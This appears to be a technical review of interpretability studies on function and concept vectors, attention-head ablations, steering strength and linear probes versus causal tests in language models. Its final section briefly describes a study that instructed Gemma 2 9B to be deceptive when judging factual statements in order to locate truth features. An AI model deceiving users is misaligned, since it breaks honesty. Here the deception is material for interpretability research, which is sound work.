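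The preprint also tested the vectors on prompts with no examples. Function vectors did much better, with about 50% against 14% for concept vectors in Llama 3.1 8B, and 58% against 2% in the 70B model. The comparison was uneven, because the function vectors summed 20 heads in the 8B model and 100 in the 70B model without scaling, while the concept vectors summed three heads and were scaled up by 10. But in the 2026 paper, Opiełka and colleagues used equal numbers of heads and the same scale, and concept vectors still had a minimal effect without examples, so the number of heads doesn't explain their failure.

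### Starting a task or strengthening one

Opiełka and colleagues propose that a model needs something like a function vector to start a task, while a concept vector can only strengthen a task already in the prompt. This would explain why concept vectors work on mixed prompts, which contain three antonym pairs, but fail on prompts without examples and in patching, where the corrupted prompt no longer shows the relation.

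Part of the contrast comes from measuring probabilities. The concept vector raised the probability of "sweet" from 2% to 51%, which multiplies its odds by about 50. If the right answer starts at 0.1% without examples, the same multiplication would raise it to only 5%, and the vector would seem to have failed despite having the same effect on the odds.

This explanation is incomplete, because function vectors start from the same low probability when there are no examples. On "salty", the English function vector multiplied the odds by about 68, not much more than the concept vector did. Starting from 0.1%, that would give about 6%, far below the 58% in the preprint. So function vectors seem to do something on a question without examples that concept vectors cannot, which gives the proposal some support.

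Concept vectors may lack information about the format, however, rather than the ability to start a task. Without examples, a model has to work out which relation to apply, that it should reply with a single word, and in which language. Opiełka and colleagues suggested in the preprint that function vectors contain lower-level details that the model needs for a correct answer. In the mixed prompts, every example supplies those details, including the translations. Adding an antonym concept vector to a prompt that contains only translation examples, or to the corrupted prompts from the patching experiment, could separate the two explanations. Both kinds of prompt show the format but not the antonym relation. Patching failed on corrupted prompts, which favours the idea that the relation must be present in the prompt, but that experiment patched one head at a time at normal strength.

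A concept vector might also work by weakening the translation task. Finding antonyms is the only other task in the prompt, so anything that disrupts translation could make an antonym more likely. Adding the concept vector for plurals to the antonym prompts would test this. If "sweet" became more likely by the same amount, the antonym vector would not be strengthening antonyms in particular.

The other half of the proposal, that FV heads are necessary for starting a task, is doubtful for a different reason. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) compares FV heads with heads chosen by a mean-field analysis, which describes the average behaviour of attention. In Gemma 2 2B, the two sets mostly differed, and the mean-field heads were in earlier layers. Neither set was consistently better at inducing tasks without examples.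 On antonyms, the standard function vector scored 0.57, and the vector built entirely by the mean-field method scored 0.76. A vector built from the FV heads by the mean-field method scored 0.82. Heads outside the usual FV set can therefore start a task, at least in that model, and the result depends on how the vector is built as well as on which heads are used.

### Responding to a vector and using the heads behind it

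In the preprint, Opiełka and colleagues concluded from steering that models use the information in concept vectors. The 2026 paper more cautiously says that CV heads do not appear to drive the model's behaviour in these tasks. The caution is right because steering adds a vector to the residual stream without changing the heads, and the later layers respond to that vector wherever it came from. Successful steering shows that these layers can respond to a direction when it is strong enough, but in an ordinary run the CV heads may write too little along that direction to affect the model's behaviour.

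Steering with a factor of 10 or 15 raises a serious concern because it can change the residual stream far more than natural differences between prompts do. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) measured this gap for effective steering. It used function vectors with a factor of 15 to put verbs into the past tense in a Qwen model, and a factor of 10 to translate English into Spanish in a Llama model. The natural change was the difference in the residual stream between a prompt with correct examples and one with shuffled answers. The steering vectors were 77 times as long as the typical natural change in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama.

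Shih and colleagues then compared several interventions on shuffled prompts. They measured each one against the gain from copying in the correct prompt's activations at the last token, in the chosen layer and every later layer.

| Intervention at one layer | Qwen, share of the reference gain | Llama, share of the reference gain |
|---|---|---|
| Function vector at full strength | 54% | 82% |
| Function vector shrunk to the size of the natural change | 0.7% | 1.7% |
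| The correct prompt's own activity | 1.4% | −1.5% |

Shrinking the vector to a natural size removed nearly all of its effect. Copying in the model's own activity from a correct prompt, at that layer alone, also had almost no effect, so the full-strength vector was not simply restoring a state that the model normally reaches there. The researchers tested only two combinations of model and task, chosen because steering worked well on them. The vectors came from FV heads, so the amplified concept vectors would need the same test.

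Control vectors of equal size also gave different results in the two models. In Llama, none of them came close to the right function vector. In Qwen, three of them worked at least as well as the right function vector, with 61% to 67% of the reference gain, and one of those three was the plural vector, which is the function vector for a different task.

A strong vector can even work through parts of a network that are normally inactive. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tiny network with three hidden units, which classifies an input as A if any unit is active and as B otherwise. The two natural A inputs activate the first or the second unit, and the two natural B inputs activate none. Adding the average difference between A and B to the B inputs makes the network classify both as A. But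 for one of them, the only active unit is the third, which no natural input activates, so steering it successfully reveals nothing about how the network recognises A.

Successful steering also does not show that the chosen heads are special, because other heads may work just as well. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) chose the 16 heads, out of 1,024 in a 7-billion-parameter model, where probes best distinguished true answers from false ones. Simple steering at these heads made the model more truthful than simple steering at random heads. But when the researchers optimised the edit for each location, random sets of 16 heads often worked just as well. They also tried 24 heads one at a time. Steering worked about as well as fine-tuning the whole model at five of them, none of which had high probe accuracy. Opiełka and colleagues did not optimise their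 vectors in this way, so their result is a little more informative about the heads, but a vector that works at certain heads still does not show that the model does the task there.

Testing whether a model normally relies on its CV heads requires removing them during ordinary runs. Pinier and colleagues did this on a different task, and accuracy fell more than when they removed random heads.

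## Abstract sequence patterns in 17 models: removing each set of heads

Pinier and colleagues removed CV heads, FV heads and several other sets during ordinary runs of 17 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. The models had to complete sequences such as "hat hat hat risk hat hat hat", where the eighth word should be "risk". The words are arbitrary, so the model must infer the pattern, here AAABAAA → B. Each prompt contained three solved sequences with the same pattern but different words, followed by an unsolved one.

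The eight patterns were AAABAAAB, ABABCDCD, ABBAABBA, ABBACDDC, ABBCABBC, ABCAABCA, ABCDDCBA and ABCDEEDC. The models came from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, plus Phi-4 and a Llama model that DeepSeek trained to imitate its reasoning model R1. The removal tests used multiple-choice prompts, in which the model had to answer with the right word out of four. Before any heads were removed, accuracy ranged from 25% (chance level) to 87.5%, with an average of about 63%.

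### Three scores for every head

The patching score is the average indirect effect, which Pinier and colleagues mostly estimated with attribution patching, the faster, gradient-based method. They corrupted a prompt by replacing the opening items of each sequence, such as the AAAB in AAABAAA, with random draws from the same words. The FV heads for this task are those with the highest patching scores.

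For this score, Pinier and colleagues averaged a head's clean output over all eight patterns together, whereas Opiełka and colleagues averaged over prompts for a single word relation. The average for antonyms could therefore give later layers the information that the relation was "antonym", but an average over all eight patterns can't indicate which one to complete. A head that only identified the pattern could easily score near zero, even if the model depended on it, so removal is a fairer test of CV heads here than patching.

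The concept score is calculated as before, with a design matrix for "same pattern". It covers 1,200 prompts, which present each pattern in English words, German words and symbols, as both open-ended and multiple-choice questions.

The brain score compares each head's outputs with human brain recordings. Pinier, Acuña Vargas and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Show Signs of Alignment with Human Neurocognition*, had recorded electroencephalography (EEG), the electrical activity at the scalp, while 25 people solved these puzzles with icons instead of words. The brain score uses the signals from 17 frontal electrodes during the 600 milliseconds after a person's gaze landed on an item in the sequence. Averaging these signals by pattern gives eight waveforms. The dissimilarity of two patterns is one minus the correlation between their waveforms, so the eight patterns form an 8×8 matrix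 with 28 distinct pairs. The researchers built the same kind of matrix from each head's outputs, and the head's brain score is the rank correlation between its 28 values and the human ones.

Some of the "brain-aligned" heads were probably selected by chance, since 28 values are not many for ranking thousands of heads. If the pairs were independent, about one unrelated head in 40 would score above 0.38 by chance, or roughly 130 heads in Llama 3.1 70B. The pairs are not independent, because each pattern appears in seven of them, and this probably makes chance matches more common. The human data are also noisy. In the 2025 study, even the layers that best separated the patterns had correlations of only 0.17 to 0.25 with the frontal recordings, and none was statistically significant.

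### How the scores relate to each other

The rank correlation between brain and patching scores was close to zero in every model, with a mean of 0.017 and a range from −0.017 to 0.077. The correlation between brain and concept scores averaged 0.10 but varied much more, from −0.20 to 0.33. It was positive in every Llama model and in the Qwen models without instruction tuning, the later training that teaches a model to follow requests, and negative in all the instruction-tuned Qwen models and in Phi-4. The human data were the same for every model, so it's hard to argue from these numbers that brain-like heads are generally the ones that encode abstract patterns.

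However, a rank correlation over all heads gives little information about the few highest-ranked heads, and noise among the many heads with almost no patching effect pulls it towards zero.

The same problem appears in a comparison of attribution patching with full patching in Llama 3.1 70B. The two sets of effects had a Pearson correlation of 0.983 but a rank correlation of 0.60. The Pearson correlation mostly reflects the few heads with large effects, and the methods agree on those. They shared 95% of their top 20 heads, 90% of their top 50 and 91% of their top 150. The rank correlation gives equal weight to thousands of heads whose effects hardly differ. Attribution patching was therefore good enough for choosing the top heads, at least in this model.

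Pinier and colleagues did not run the check in the other 16 models, and attribution patching has done worse in some other tests. But its errors would put less important heads into the FV set and make removing that set look less harmful, so these errors can't explain why removing FV heads did the most damage.

### The removal curves

For each ranking, the researchers set the output of the top head to zero at every token position, then did the same for the top two, three, five and so on, until no heads were left. At each step, they compared the model's accuracy with its average accuracy after zeroing five random sets of the same size. The table gives the largest gap between the two accuracies, averaged over the 17 models.

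| Heads removed first | Largest accuracy loss beyond random removal | Share of heads removed at that point |
|---|---|---|
| Highest patching scores (FV heads) | 42.6 points | 12.5% |
| Highest concept scores (CV heads) | 20.7 points | 19.5% |
| Highest brain scores | 12.8 points | 24.5% |

FV heads are the most important of the three sets. In Llama 3.1 70B, removing 125 of them, or 2.4% of all heads, cut accuracy from 71.5% to below 25%, and removing 800 cut it to zero. A model that had lost only the pattern could still get a quarter of the answers right by picking one of the four options at random. Since accuracy fell to zero, these heads must also support something more basic, such as answering with one of the listed words. This fits the earlier finding that FV heads carry a lot of information about the format.

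The 42.6-point figure may even understate the difference. The models averaged 63% at the start, so a loss of that size leaves them with 20% at most. After that, they have little accuracy left to lose, while removing random sets keeps lowering accuracy, so the gap has to shrink.

The result for CV heads is more surprising, because patching did not pick them out on word relations. Averaged over the first 30% of heads removed, removing CV heads hurt performance more than removing random heads in all 17 models. The peak loss was about half that for FV heads, so CV heads matter less on sequence patterns but still contribute. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (Studdiford and Lupyan, 2026) found a similar order of importance among single neurons. In that study, models encoded the abstract structure of everyday situations, but neurons sensitive to specific content did more to make the models' answers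 resemble people's.

Removing brain-aligned heads from Llama 3.1 70B, the first model the researchers studied, did about as much damage as removing random heads. Across all 17 models, removing brain-aligned heads did somewhat more damage than removing random ones, and this was true in 15 of them individually. In *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026), Merlin and Toneva instead trained language models so that their activity predicted brain recordings less well, and the models then did worse on language tasks. The two results are compatible because such training changes the whole model and may damage much more than a particular set of heads.

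### What the loss from CV heads could mean

The model evidently depends on its CV heads, but not necessarily on the pattern they encode. The concept score measures a head's output at the last token, whereas the researchers zeroed the head at every token. If a CV head also had an unrelated function earlier in the prompt, zeroing it would remove that too.

Removing CV heads may also remove some FV heads. On word relations in Llama 3.1 70B, the top 100 heads in the CV and FV rankings shared about three times as many heads as expected by chance. Pinier and colleagues do not report the overlap on sequence patterns, but if it is similar, removing CV heads also removes more FV heads than random removal does. Removing just 125 FV heads brought Llama 3.1 70B below chance, and 19.5% of its heads is about 1,000.

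In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt dealt with a similar overlap by leaving the top FV heads intact when they removed induction heads. The most useful next experiment would be to do the same when removing CV heads. If most of the 20.7-point loss remained, there would be much stronger evidence that CV heads matter in their own right.

The damage may also not be specific to sequence patterns, since a model missing a fifth of its heads may be worse at almost everything. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, tested for specificity using five heads in GPT-2 small that mattered for copying words. Removing them hurt copying far more than removing random heads did. But the extra damage to copying, compared with arithmetic, was not reliably larger than for random sets, and it was weaker in a larger rerun. Pinier and colleagues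 tested some of their rankings on other tasks, but not the CV ranking.

### Zero is not a neutral value

Setting a head's output to zero puts the model into a state that it never reaches by itself. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for a component. To see what zeroing takes away, split a head's output on prompt $x$ into two parts, as *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) does:

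$$a(x) = \mu + \delta(x)$$

Here $\mu$ is the head's average output over a set of prompts, and $\delta(x)$ is how its output on this prompt differs from that average. Zeroing removes both parts, while mean ablation replaces the output with $\mu$ and so removes only $\delta(x)$.

The distinction matters especially for CV heads. If we average over all eight patterns equally, everything that distinguishes one pattern from another is in $\delta(x)$. Later layers may rely on $\mu$ as a constant input, so zeroing a CV head could harm performance for reasons unrelated to patterns. Mean ablation would more directly test whether the model uses the pattern information.

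The choice between zeroing heads and replacing their outputs with averages may not make much difference in practice. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026), zeroing the five heads in Llama 3.1 8B that mattered most for school-level maths problems lowered performance on those problems by 40.6%, while replacing their outputs with averages lowered it by 36.3%. Yin and Steinhardt also got similar results with different kinds of ablation. The random sets in the 17-model study partly control for the effects of zeroing, since the researchers zeroed those heads too. But random heads are a fair comparison only if their average outputs matter about as much as those of CV heads, and nobody has checked this.

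### Different prompts for choosing and testing

The researchers chose FV heads using open-ended prompts but tested their removal on multiple-choice ones. On word relations, the best FV heads for the two formats were mostly different, so ranking them on multiple-choice prompts might have produced an even steeper fall. CV heads had no such disadvantage, because the concept score covers both formats. The mismatch therefore makes the larger effect of removing FV heads more convincing.

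The multiple-choice format makes the size of the losses harder to interpret. In a separate evaluation, Llama 3.1 70B solved 90% of the open-ended English sequences but only 68.5% of the multiple-choice ones, so many of its multiple-choice errors must come from how it handles the options rather than from failing to see the pattern. Removing a set of heads could make the model worse at handling the options without affecting its ability to recognize the pattern.

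The eight patterns also differ in how abstract they are. In four of them, including AAABAAAB and ABBCABBC, the second half repeats the first, so a model can find the answer by copying. The other four require it to apply the first half's structure to new words or to reverse all or part of the sequence. The patching score averages over all eight patterns, so some FV heads may have been selected because they help with copying. Separate removal curves for the two groups of patterns would show whether CV heads matter more when copying is not enough.

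### Repetition heads

Pinier and colleagues also examined which words the 20 heads with the highest brain scores in Llama 3.1 70B attend to. Nine attended more to the word that appears only once, such as "risk" in the example, and the researchers call these novelty heads. Seven attended more to repeated words and are called repetition heads. The remaining four resembled both groups. The researchers then averaged the attention within each of the two main groups and ranked every head in every model by its similarity to these averages.

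Repetition heads looked like a possible source of the concept representation. In Llama 3.1 70B, heads with a stronger repetition profile tended to have higher concept scores (correlation 0.45), and repetition heads and CV heads occupied overlapping layers. If repetition heads help build the representation in CV heads, removing them should damage it.

To test this, the researchers zeroed the 130 heads with the strongest repetition profile and recorded the outputs of 73 CV heads in later layers. Accuracy fell from 70.5% to 65%. But the similarities among each CV head's outputs correlated more strongly between open-ended and multiple-choice prompts, with the average correlation rising from 0.401 to 0.427, and a pattern classifier still made no errors.

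This is good evidence that the repetition heads do not supply the measured representation. Most of that evidence comes from the similarity result, because the classifier also made no errors in the other conditions, including one in which accuracy fell by 15 points. The classifier used the outputs of 73 heads, so it could probably still classify correctly despite a lot of damage.

The model may have lost something else it needs. To answer "risk", it has to recognise the pattern AAAB and also work out which word B stands for. Repetition heads might help it keep track of the words, which would explain why accuracy fell while the pattern remained readable, but the experiment did not test this.

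### The effect of location

Across the 17 models, removing repetition heads lowered performance by up to 11.2 points more than removing random heads. But the random heads came from all layers, while the 130 strongest repetition heads in Llama 3.1 70B lie between layers 16 and 35 of 80. If heads in those layers are generally more important, almost any set chosen from them will look important compared with a random set from all layers.

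The researchers' control experiments suggest that location matters a great deal. The table shows their results alongside those from the removal curves for the same model.

| Heads removed from Llama 3.1 70B | Number | Accuracy loss |
|---|---|---|
| FV heads | 125 | More than 46 points |
| Repetition heads | 130 | 5.5 points |
| Novelty heads from about the same layers as the repetition heads | 130 | 15 points |
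| Heads with neither profile, from the same layers | 25 | 3.8 points (mean of five sets) |
| Heads with the strongest novelty profile, from any layer | 800 | 8 points |
| Random heads from any layer | 800 | More than 21 points |

The most informative comparison is with random sets of 25 heads from the same layers. The researchers chose this size so that removing a set would lower the log-probability of the right answer by as much as removing the 130 repetition heads did. Removing 25 heads lowered it slightly more, but reduced accuracy slightly less. On average, a repetition head therefore seems to matter less than other heads in those layers. The 11.2 points may come mostly from which layers the repetition heads are in.

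The same concern applies to CV heads, which are also concentrated in a limited range of layers. Their advantage over random heads could shrink if the random heads came from the same layers, and Pinier and colleagues list the lack of this comparison as a limitation. Layer position is much less likely to explain the result for FV heads, because removing 125 of them did three times as much damage as removing 130 novelty heads from the middle layers.

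Location does not always make such a difference. In Huang's experiment, removing the chosen heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 0.412. Removing five random heads lowered it by 0.029 on average, and removing five from the same layers as the chosen heads lowered it by 0.051, so matching the layers changed the comparison very little.

### Novelty heads

Novelty heads attend where people look, but removing them usually hurts a model less than removing random heads. Averaged over the 17 models, removing novelty heads was never more than 0.3 points worse than removing random heads, and it was 14 points better when 30% of heads were removed. Llama 3.1 70B was also tested on eight further tasks, ranging from ordinary prose to finding a fact in a long text. Novelty heads were less important than random heads on seven of these tasks and about equally important on prose.

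The comparison with human gaze used how long people looked at each item in a sequence. For each model, the researchers averaged the attention of the 1% of heads with the strongest novelty profile. This average correlated positively with the gaze data in every model, with a mean correlation of 0.37, while the correlation for repetition heads was always negative. These correlations were calculated after subtracting the average for each position, so they measure how attention changes from one pattern to another. Without that subtraction, the correlation for novelty heads is slightly below zero, so these heads do not share people's general preference for certain positions.

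In five of the eight patterns, the only word that appears once is also the right answer. The correlation averaged 0.47 on those five and 0.12 on the other three. People may be looking at this word because it appears once or because it is the answer, and these patterns can't distinguish the two explanations. FV heads also attended to this word on the same five patterns. Where a head attends is therefore a poor guide to whether the model depends on that head.

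The attention weights of a head always add up to one, so even a head with nothing useful to contribute has to attend to something. Many such heads may put most of their weight on the first token of the prompt. In *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025) treat this as a sign of inactivity. Novelty heads could be inactive in a less obvious way, by attending to a meaningful word but writing little that later layers use. Pinier and colleagues suggest that the novelty profile may be a by-product of the model's design and training, but note that this would not explain why it favours distinctive words.

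The 15-point loss in the table is a reason for caution. Removing 130 novelty heads from the middle layers did almost twice as much damage as removing the 800 heads with the strongest novelty profile. "Novelty head" is a broad category, since on average 47% of a model's heads match the profile reasonably well. It seems to include many heads the model can do without and some it clearly needs.

A small overall loss can also hide large effects that cancel out. Wang (2026) found in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* that some of the heads that responded to the examples in a prompt supported the right answer and others worked against it. Removing the second kind raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 points in all six combinations of model and task. In one combination, removing either kind alone shifted the model's preference for the right answer considerably, in opposite directions, and removing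 both left it almost unchanged. If novelty heads are a similar mixture, removing them all at once would make them seem to have little effect. Ablating them one at a time, or in small groups from the same layer, would show whether they are such a mixture.

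## The same comparison with linear probes

Opiełka et al. and Pinier et al. used RSA to measure what heads encode, but RSA can miss a concept when the input format dominates a head's activity. Several studies have compared linear probes with interventions and also found mismatches, though mostly for tokens, layers and directions instead of single heads. Probes can sometimes decode information from activity that has no effect on the model's output, and they sometimes have trouble decoding it from activity that does. RSA's sensitivity to input format is therefore probably not the only reason its results differ from those of causal tests.

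### An image model that counts

*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) studies a vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and treats each patch as a token. An extra token, called CLS (for "classification"), gathers information about the whole image, and the model's answer comes from this token after the last of 12 layers. Huang and Chang trained the model to count one to ten black shapes on a grid, and it counted perfectly on new images.

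For the patching experiments, Huang and Chang used pairs of images. In the main example, one image contains a small square, A, and a longer rectangle, B, while the other contains only A. The model answers "2" for the first image and "1" for the second. They copied the activations at particular tokens from one run into the other, one layer at a time, and measured the difference between the logits for "2" and "1".

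| Activity copied | Copied from | Copied into | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object B | Two-object image | One-object image | 1 becomes 2, in early layers only |
| Empty patches where B would be | One-object image | Two-object image | 2 becomes 1, in early layers only |
| Object A | Two-object image | One-object image | 1 becomes 2, in middle layers |
| Object A | One-object image | Two-object image | 2 becomes 1, in middle layers |
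| CLS token | Two-object image | One-object image | 1 becomes 2, in final layers only |
| CLS token | One-object image | Two-object image | 2 becomes 1, in final layers only |

The results for object B are expected, since copying its tokens adds an object and copying the empty patches removes one. The results for object A are more surprising. A is in both images, so copying its token would change nothing if the token carried information only about A. By the middle layers, the token must also carry some information about the rest of the image.

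Huang and Chang then trained probes to read the total count from an object token, a background token or the CLS token. In the early layers, all the probes did badly. In the middle layers, where copying object A changed the answer, the probes still could not read the count precisely from object tokens. Their accuracy on these tokens exceeded 90% only in the final layers, where copying the tokens no longer had any effect. Accuracy on the CLS token was already above 90% in the middle layers, but copying that token changed the answer only in the final layers.

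The architecture guarantees part of this result. After the last layer, no attention remains to carry information from the object tokens to the CLS token, so the object tokens cannot affect the answer, and copying the CLS token must reproduce the answer from the other image. In an example with four objects, copying the rectangle's activity into an image of the rectangle alone raised the answer from 1 to 2 at layers 6 to 8 (counting from 0), but had no effect at layers 9 to 11. The architecture alone doesn't explain the lack of an effect at layers 9 and 10, because the CLS token could still have received information from the objects at those layers.

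The low probe accuracy in the middle layers is harder to interpret, because the probe had to distinguish between ten counts, while the patch only had to change the answer from 1 to 2. A rough signal for "more than one object" could be enough to change the answer that way but not to identify the exact count. This fits another example, in which the full image contained three objects. Copying the rectangle's activity into an image of the rectangle alone raised the answer from 1 to 2 but never to 3. A probe trained only to tell one object from two would be a fairer comparison, and it might be quite accurate on the middle-layer tokens.

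### Information in transit

Huang and Chang suggest that the mismatch arises because information about the count is still moving between tokens. In the middle layers, attention collects information from the object tokens and adds it to the CLS token. The CLS token may already contain enough information to reveal the count, but later layers keep adding more.

Suppose the CLS token collects evidence that is positive for "2" and negative for "1". It has received a little of this evidence by layer 6, and it receives the rest in later layers through attention to the object tokens.

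| Run | Evidence by layer 6 | Evidence added later | Total | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two objects | +1 | +4 | +5 | 2 |
| One object | −1 | −4 | −5 | 1 |
| One object, CLS token patched at layer 6 | +1 | −4 | −3 | 1 |
| One object, object token patched at layer 6 | −1 | +4 | +3 | 2 |

A probe on the CLS token at layer 6 only has to distinguish +1 from −1, which is easy if there is little noise. Yet patching that token at layer 6 doesn't change the answer, because the later layers still add −4, whereas patching the object token does, because they then add +4. Patching the CLS token at the end also changes the answer, because it replaces the whole total.

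The object tokens might be hard to read because each holds only part of the count, and attention must combine the parts to give an accurate number. In the final layers they hold a readable count, but it arrives too late to matter. This differs slightly from the "leftover" information from earlier processing that Barez and colleagues describe, because the model may never have used the count at those tokens.

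Huang and Chang call their explanation preliminary. They studied one model on artificial images and ran the patching experiments on 20 pairs. One could test the explanation by blocking attention from the object tokens to the CLS token in selected layers. If it is right, blocking this attention in the middle layers should make the model miscount, while blocking it in the last few layers should have little effect on its count.

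### Matching brackets

In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) blocked attention this way in small language models. The models had two layers with one attention head each and learned to predict the next symbol in strings of nested brackets, with 20 to 40 types of bracket. A closing bracket must match the most recent opening bracket that is still open, so after "([{}" the only closing bracket that can come next is "]".

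This task is useful because researchers can calculate every relevant variable exactly. The first is depth, the number of brackets currently open, which is 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 0 over the string "([{}])". The second is the distance between two brackets in the tree that the nesting forms. The third is the position of the matching bracket, the most recent one still open. The main measure was accuracy on closing brackets at least ten positions after their partners, and the models got at least 98% of these right.

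In the base model, linear probes predicted depth moderately well (a correlation of 0.67 with the true values) and distance only weakly (0.35). In four harder variants of the task, the depth probe explained between 71% and 89% of the variation in depth. Finding the position of the matching bracket did not require a probe, because the second layer's head put at least 98% of its attention on that bracket.

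Sharma and colleagues then took the directions that the probes had found and removed them from the 64-dimensional residual stream. Removing the depth directions had no effect on accuracy in the harder variants. The table shows how removing the distance directions affected the base model's accuracy, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Dimensions removed | Accuracy lost, distance directions | Accuracy lost, random directions |
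|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.000 | 0.197 |
| 4 | 0.006 | 0.301 |
| 8 | 0.015 | 0.485 |
| 16 | 0.316 | 0.625 |
| 32 | 0.458 | 0.751 |

The distance directions were much less important than random ones. By contrast, preventing the second layer's head from attending to the matching bracket lowered accuracy by 0.967 in the harder variants, while blocking attention to a random bracket lowered it by only 0.014.

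Depth is hardly needed for this measure of accuracy, because knowing that three brackets are open does not tell the model which of 20 types to close. The experiment still shows that a model can encode a variable it doesn't need for the behaviour being measured. Sharma and colleagues also made a stricter comparison, using the same variable for both tests. A probe could read the type of the matching bracket from the residual stream with 100% accuracy, but removing the direction it had found harmed the model's performance far less than blocking attention did.

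A few other models gave similar results. One training run produced a model that looked up the matching bracket in its first layer instead of its second. In three of four models trained to match a verb to its subject in simple English sentences, blocking the second layer's attention from the verb to the subject reduced accuracy to chance. In the fourth, accuracy fell to chance only when this attention was blocked in both layers.

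### The same directions inside the attention head

An experiment in the paper's appendix complicates the claim that the models don't use the decoded directions. An attention head's attention depends on comparing a query, a vector computed at the current position, with a key at each earlier position. Sharma and colleagues removed the probe directions from the queries and keys instead of from the residual stream. Attention to the matching bracket, normally close to 1, fell by 0.78 when they removed 8 dimensions and by 0.89 when they removed 32. They conclude that these directions help determine where the head attends, although keeping only these directions was also harmful.

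The two results may be compatible because the interventions take place at different points. Sharma and colleagues trained the probes on the output of the final layer, which comes after that layer's head has found the matching bracket. Removing a direction from that output comes too late to affect the search, whereas removing it from the queries and keys affects it directly. A variable can therefore seem unused if the researcher removes it after the model has used it.

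The fall of 0.78 may not be specific to the probe directions, since removing 8 random dimensions from the residual stream already reduced accuracy by almost half. It would help to know how much damage removing random directions does in the queries and keys. Still, the evidence better supports the claim that the models can do without the probe directions at one particular stage than the claim that these directions are "decodable but not causally used", which is too strong.

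### Removing a direction without removing the information

Even when the stage is right, removing a probe's direction may leave the information in place. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, explains this with a model that writes the same variable $y$ twice:

$$h = (y, y)$$

Suppose the probe learns to read the first number. Removing the probe's direction gives $h' = (0, y)$, so the old probe fails. But a new probe can read $y$ from the second number, and so can the rest of the model. If the model normally uses the second number, removing the first doesn't hurt its performance, even though the model depends on $y$.

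Jiang tested this in small four-layer models. After removing the direction a probe had found, Jiang trained a new probe on what was left, and it was as accurate as the first in every case checked. Jiang then repeated the removal, as Elazar and colleagues had done with BERT, until no linear probe beat chance or 100 of the 128 dimensions had been removed.

Removing the whole set of directions reversed the conclusion on two tasks, deciding whether a string has an odd number of ones and tracking a series of permutations. Removing one direction had reduced the models' accuracy by at most 4.9%. Removing the whole set eliminated between 78% and 98% of their accuracy above chance in nine of ten combinations of model and task, while removing the same number of random directions eliminated at most 4%.

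Jiang also trained models on brackets. In the transformer, removing 32 probe directions eliminated 83% of the accuracy above chance, compared with 4% for random directions. Jiang trained the models to output the depth itself, so they had to represent it, and the result doesn't contradict that of Sharma and colleagues. But it does weaken the inference that a model doesn't use a variable if removing the variable's probe directions is harmless. Training a new probe after the removal would show whether it had erased depth from the next-bracket models.

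One of Jiang's training runs shows the opposite problem. The model was a small version of Mamba, an architecture that updates a running state instead of using attention. After Jiang removed 23 directions, a new probe could tell odd from even only 51.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, but the model's accuracy did not fall. The model may have stored the answer in a nonlinear form, which a linear probe would miss. This was the only such run, so it doesn't show that the mismatch is common.

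### The most readable layer

The mismatch between layers in the counting model also appears in larger language models. Jiang trained existing models to report bracket depth and compared the layer where a probe worked best with the layer where removing its direction did the most damage. In Pythia 160M, the probe worked best at the last of 12 layers, with 98.8% accuracy, but removal did the most damage four layers earlier, where it lowered performance by 30 percentage points. In a 24-layer Mamba model, removing the direction lowered performance by less than one point at the layer where the probe worked best, but by 46 points four layers earlier. The damage varied a lot between training runs. Jiang notes that it also measures how sensitive a layer is to losing a single direction, which is different from whether the model needs the variable there.

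A probe also can't locate a component if it succeeds at every layer. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied Chameleon 7B, a model trained on both text and images. A probe distinguished navigation problems from logic problems with 100% accuracy at all 32 layers, because the two kinds of prompt use different words. Removing, at layer 5 alone, the direction that separates text from images cut accuracy on navigation by 27.6 points without harming logic. A probe restricted to that direction agreed much better with the interventions, and its accuracy peaked at the layer where removal did the most damage.

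BAGEL uses separate paths to understand and generate images. A probe restricted to the corresponding direction in the understanding path reached 73% accuracy, but removing that direction did not selectively harm spatial reasoning.

### Truth features

Researchers can also compare the two tests on smaller pieces of a layer's activity. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites this activity as a sum of features, only a few of which are active at a time. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) used one with 16,384 features to examine a probe for truth in Gemma 2 9B. They instructed the model to be deceptive when judging whether factual statements were true or false. They then ranked the features by how closely each one's direction matched the probe's, and again by the gradient of the model's preference for "True" over "False". Only 22 features were in the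 top 200 of both rankings, although chance alone would give about two.

To check the rankings, Tiwari and colleagues removed features from the model's activity and counted how often its answer changed.

| What they removed | Answers changed |
|---|---|
| 16 features closest to the probe's direction | 6.1% |
| 16 features with the largest gradients | 5.4% |
| 16 features ranked high by both | 12.1% |
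| 16 features chosen by both their direction and how active they are | 17.6% |
| 16 random features | 0.8% |
| The probe's whole direction | 18.1% |

The table doesn't really support interpreting the small overlap as a disagreement between what is readable and what has an effect. The gradient ranking was no better than the probe ranking at finding features that change the answer, so it is a poor stand-in for causal importance. The probe's direction as a whole also had a considerable effect. The best set of 16 features came from a procedure designed to reproduce the probe's output, without any information about the model's answers. It succeeded because it took into account how active each feature was, which the simple probe ranking ignored. The main problem was therefore how the researchers first ranked the probe's features. They tested one layer of one model, and the features ranked high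 by both measures mostly pushed answers from "True" to "False", whether or not that made them correct.

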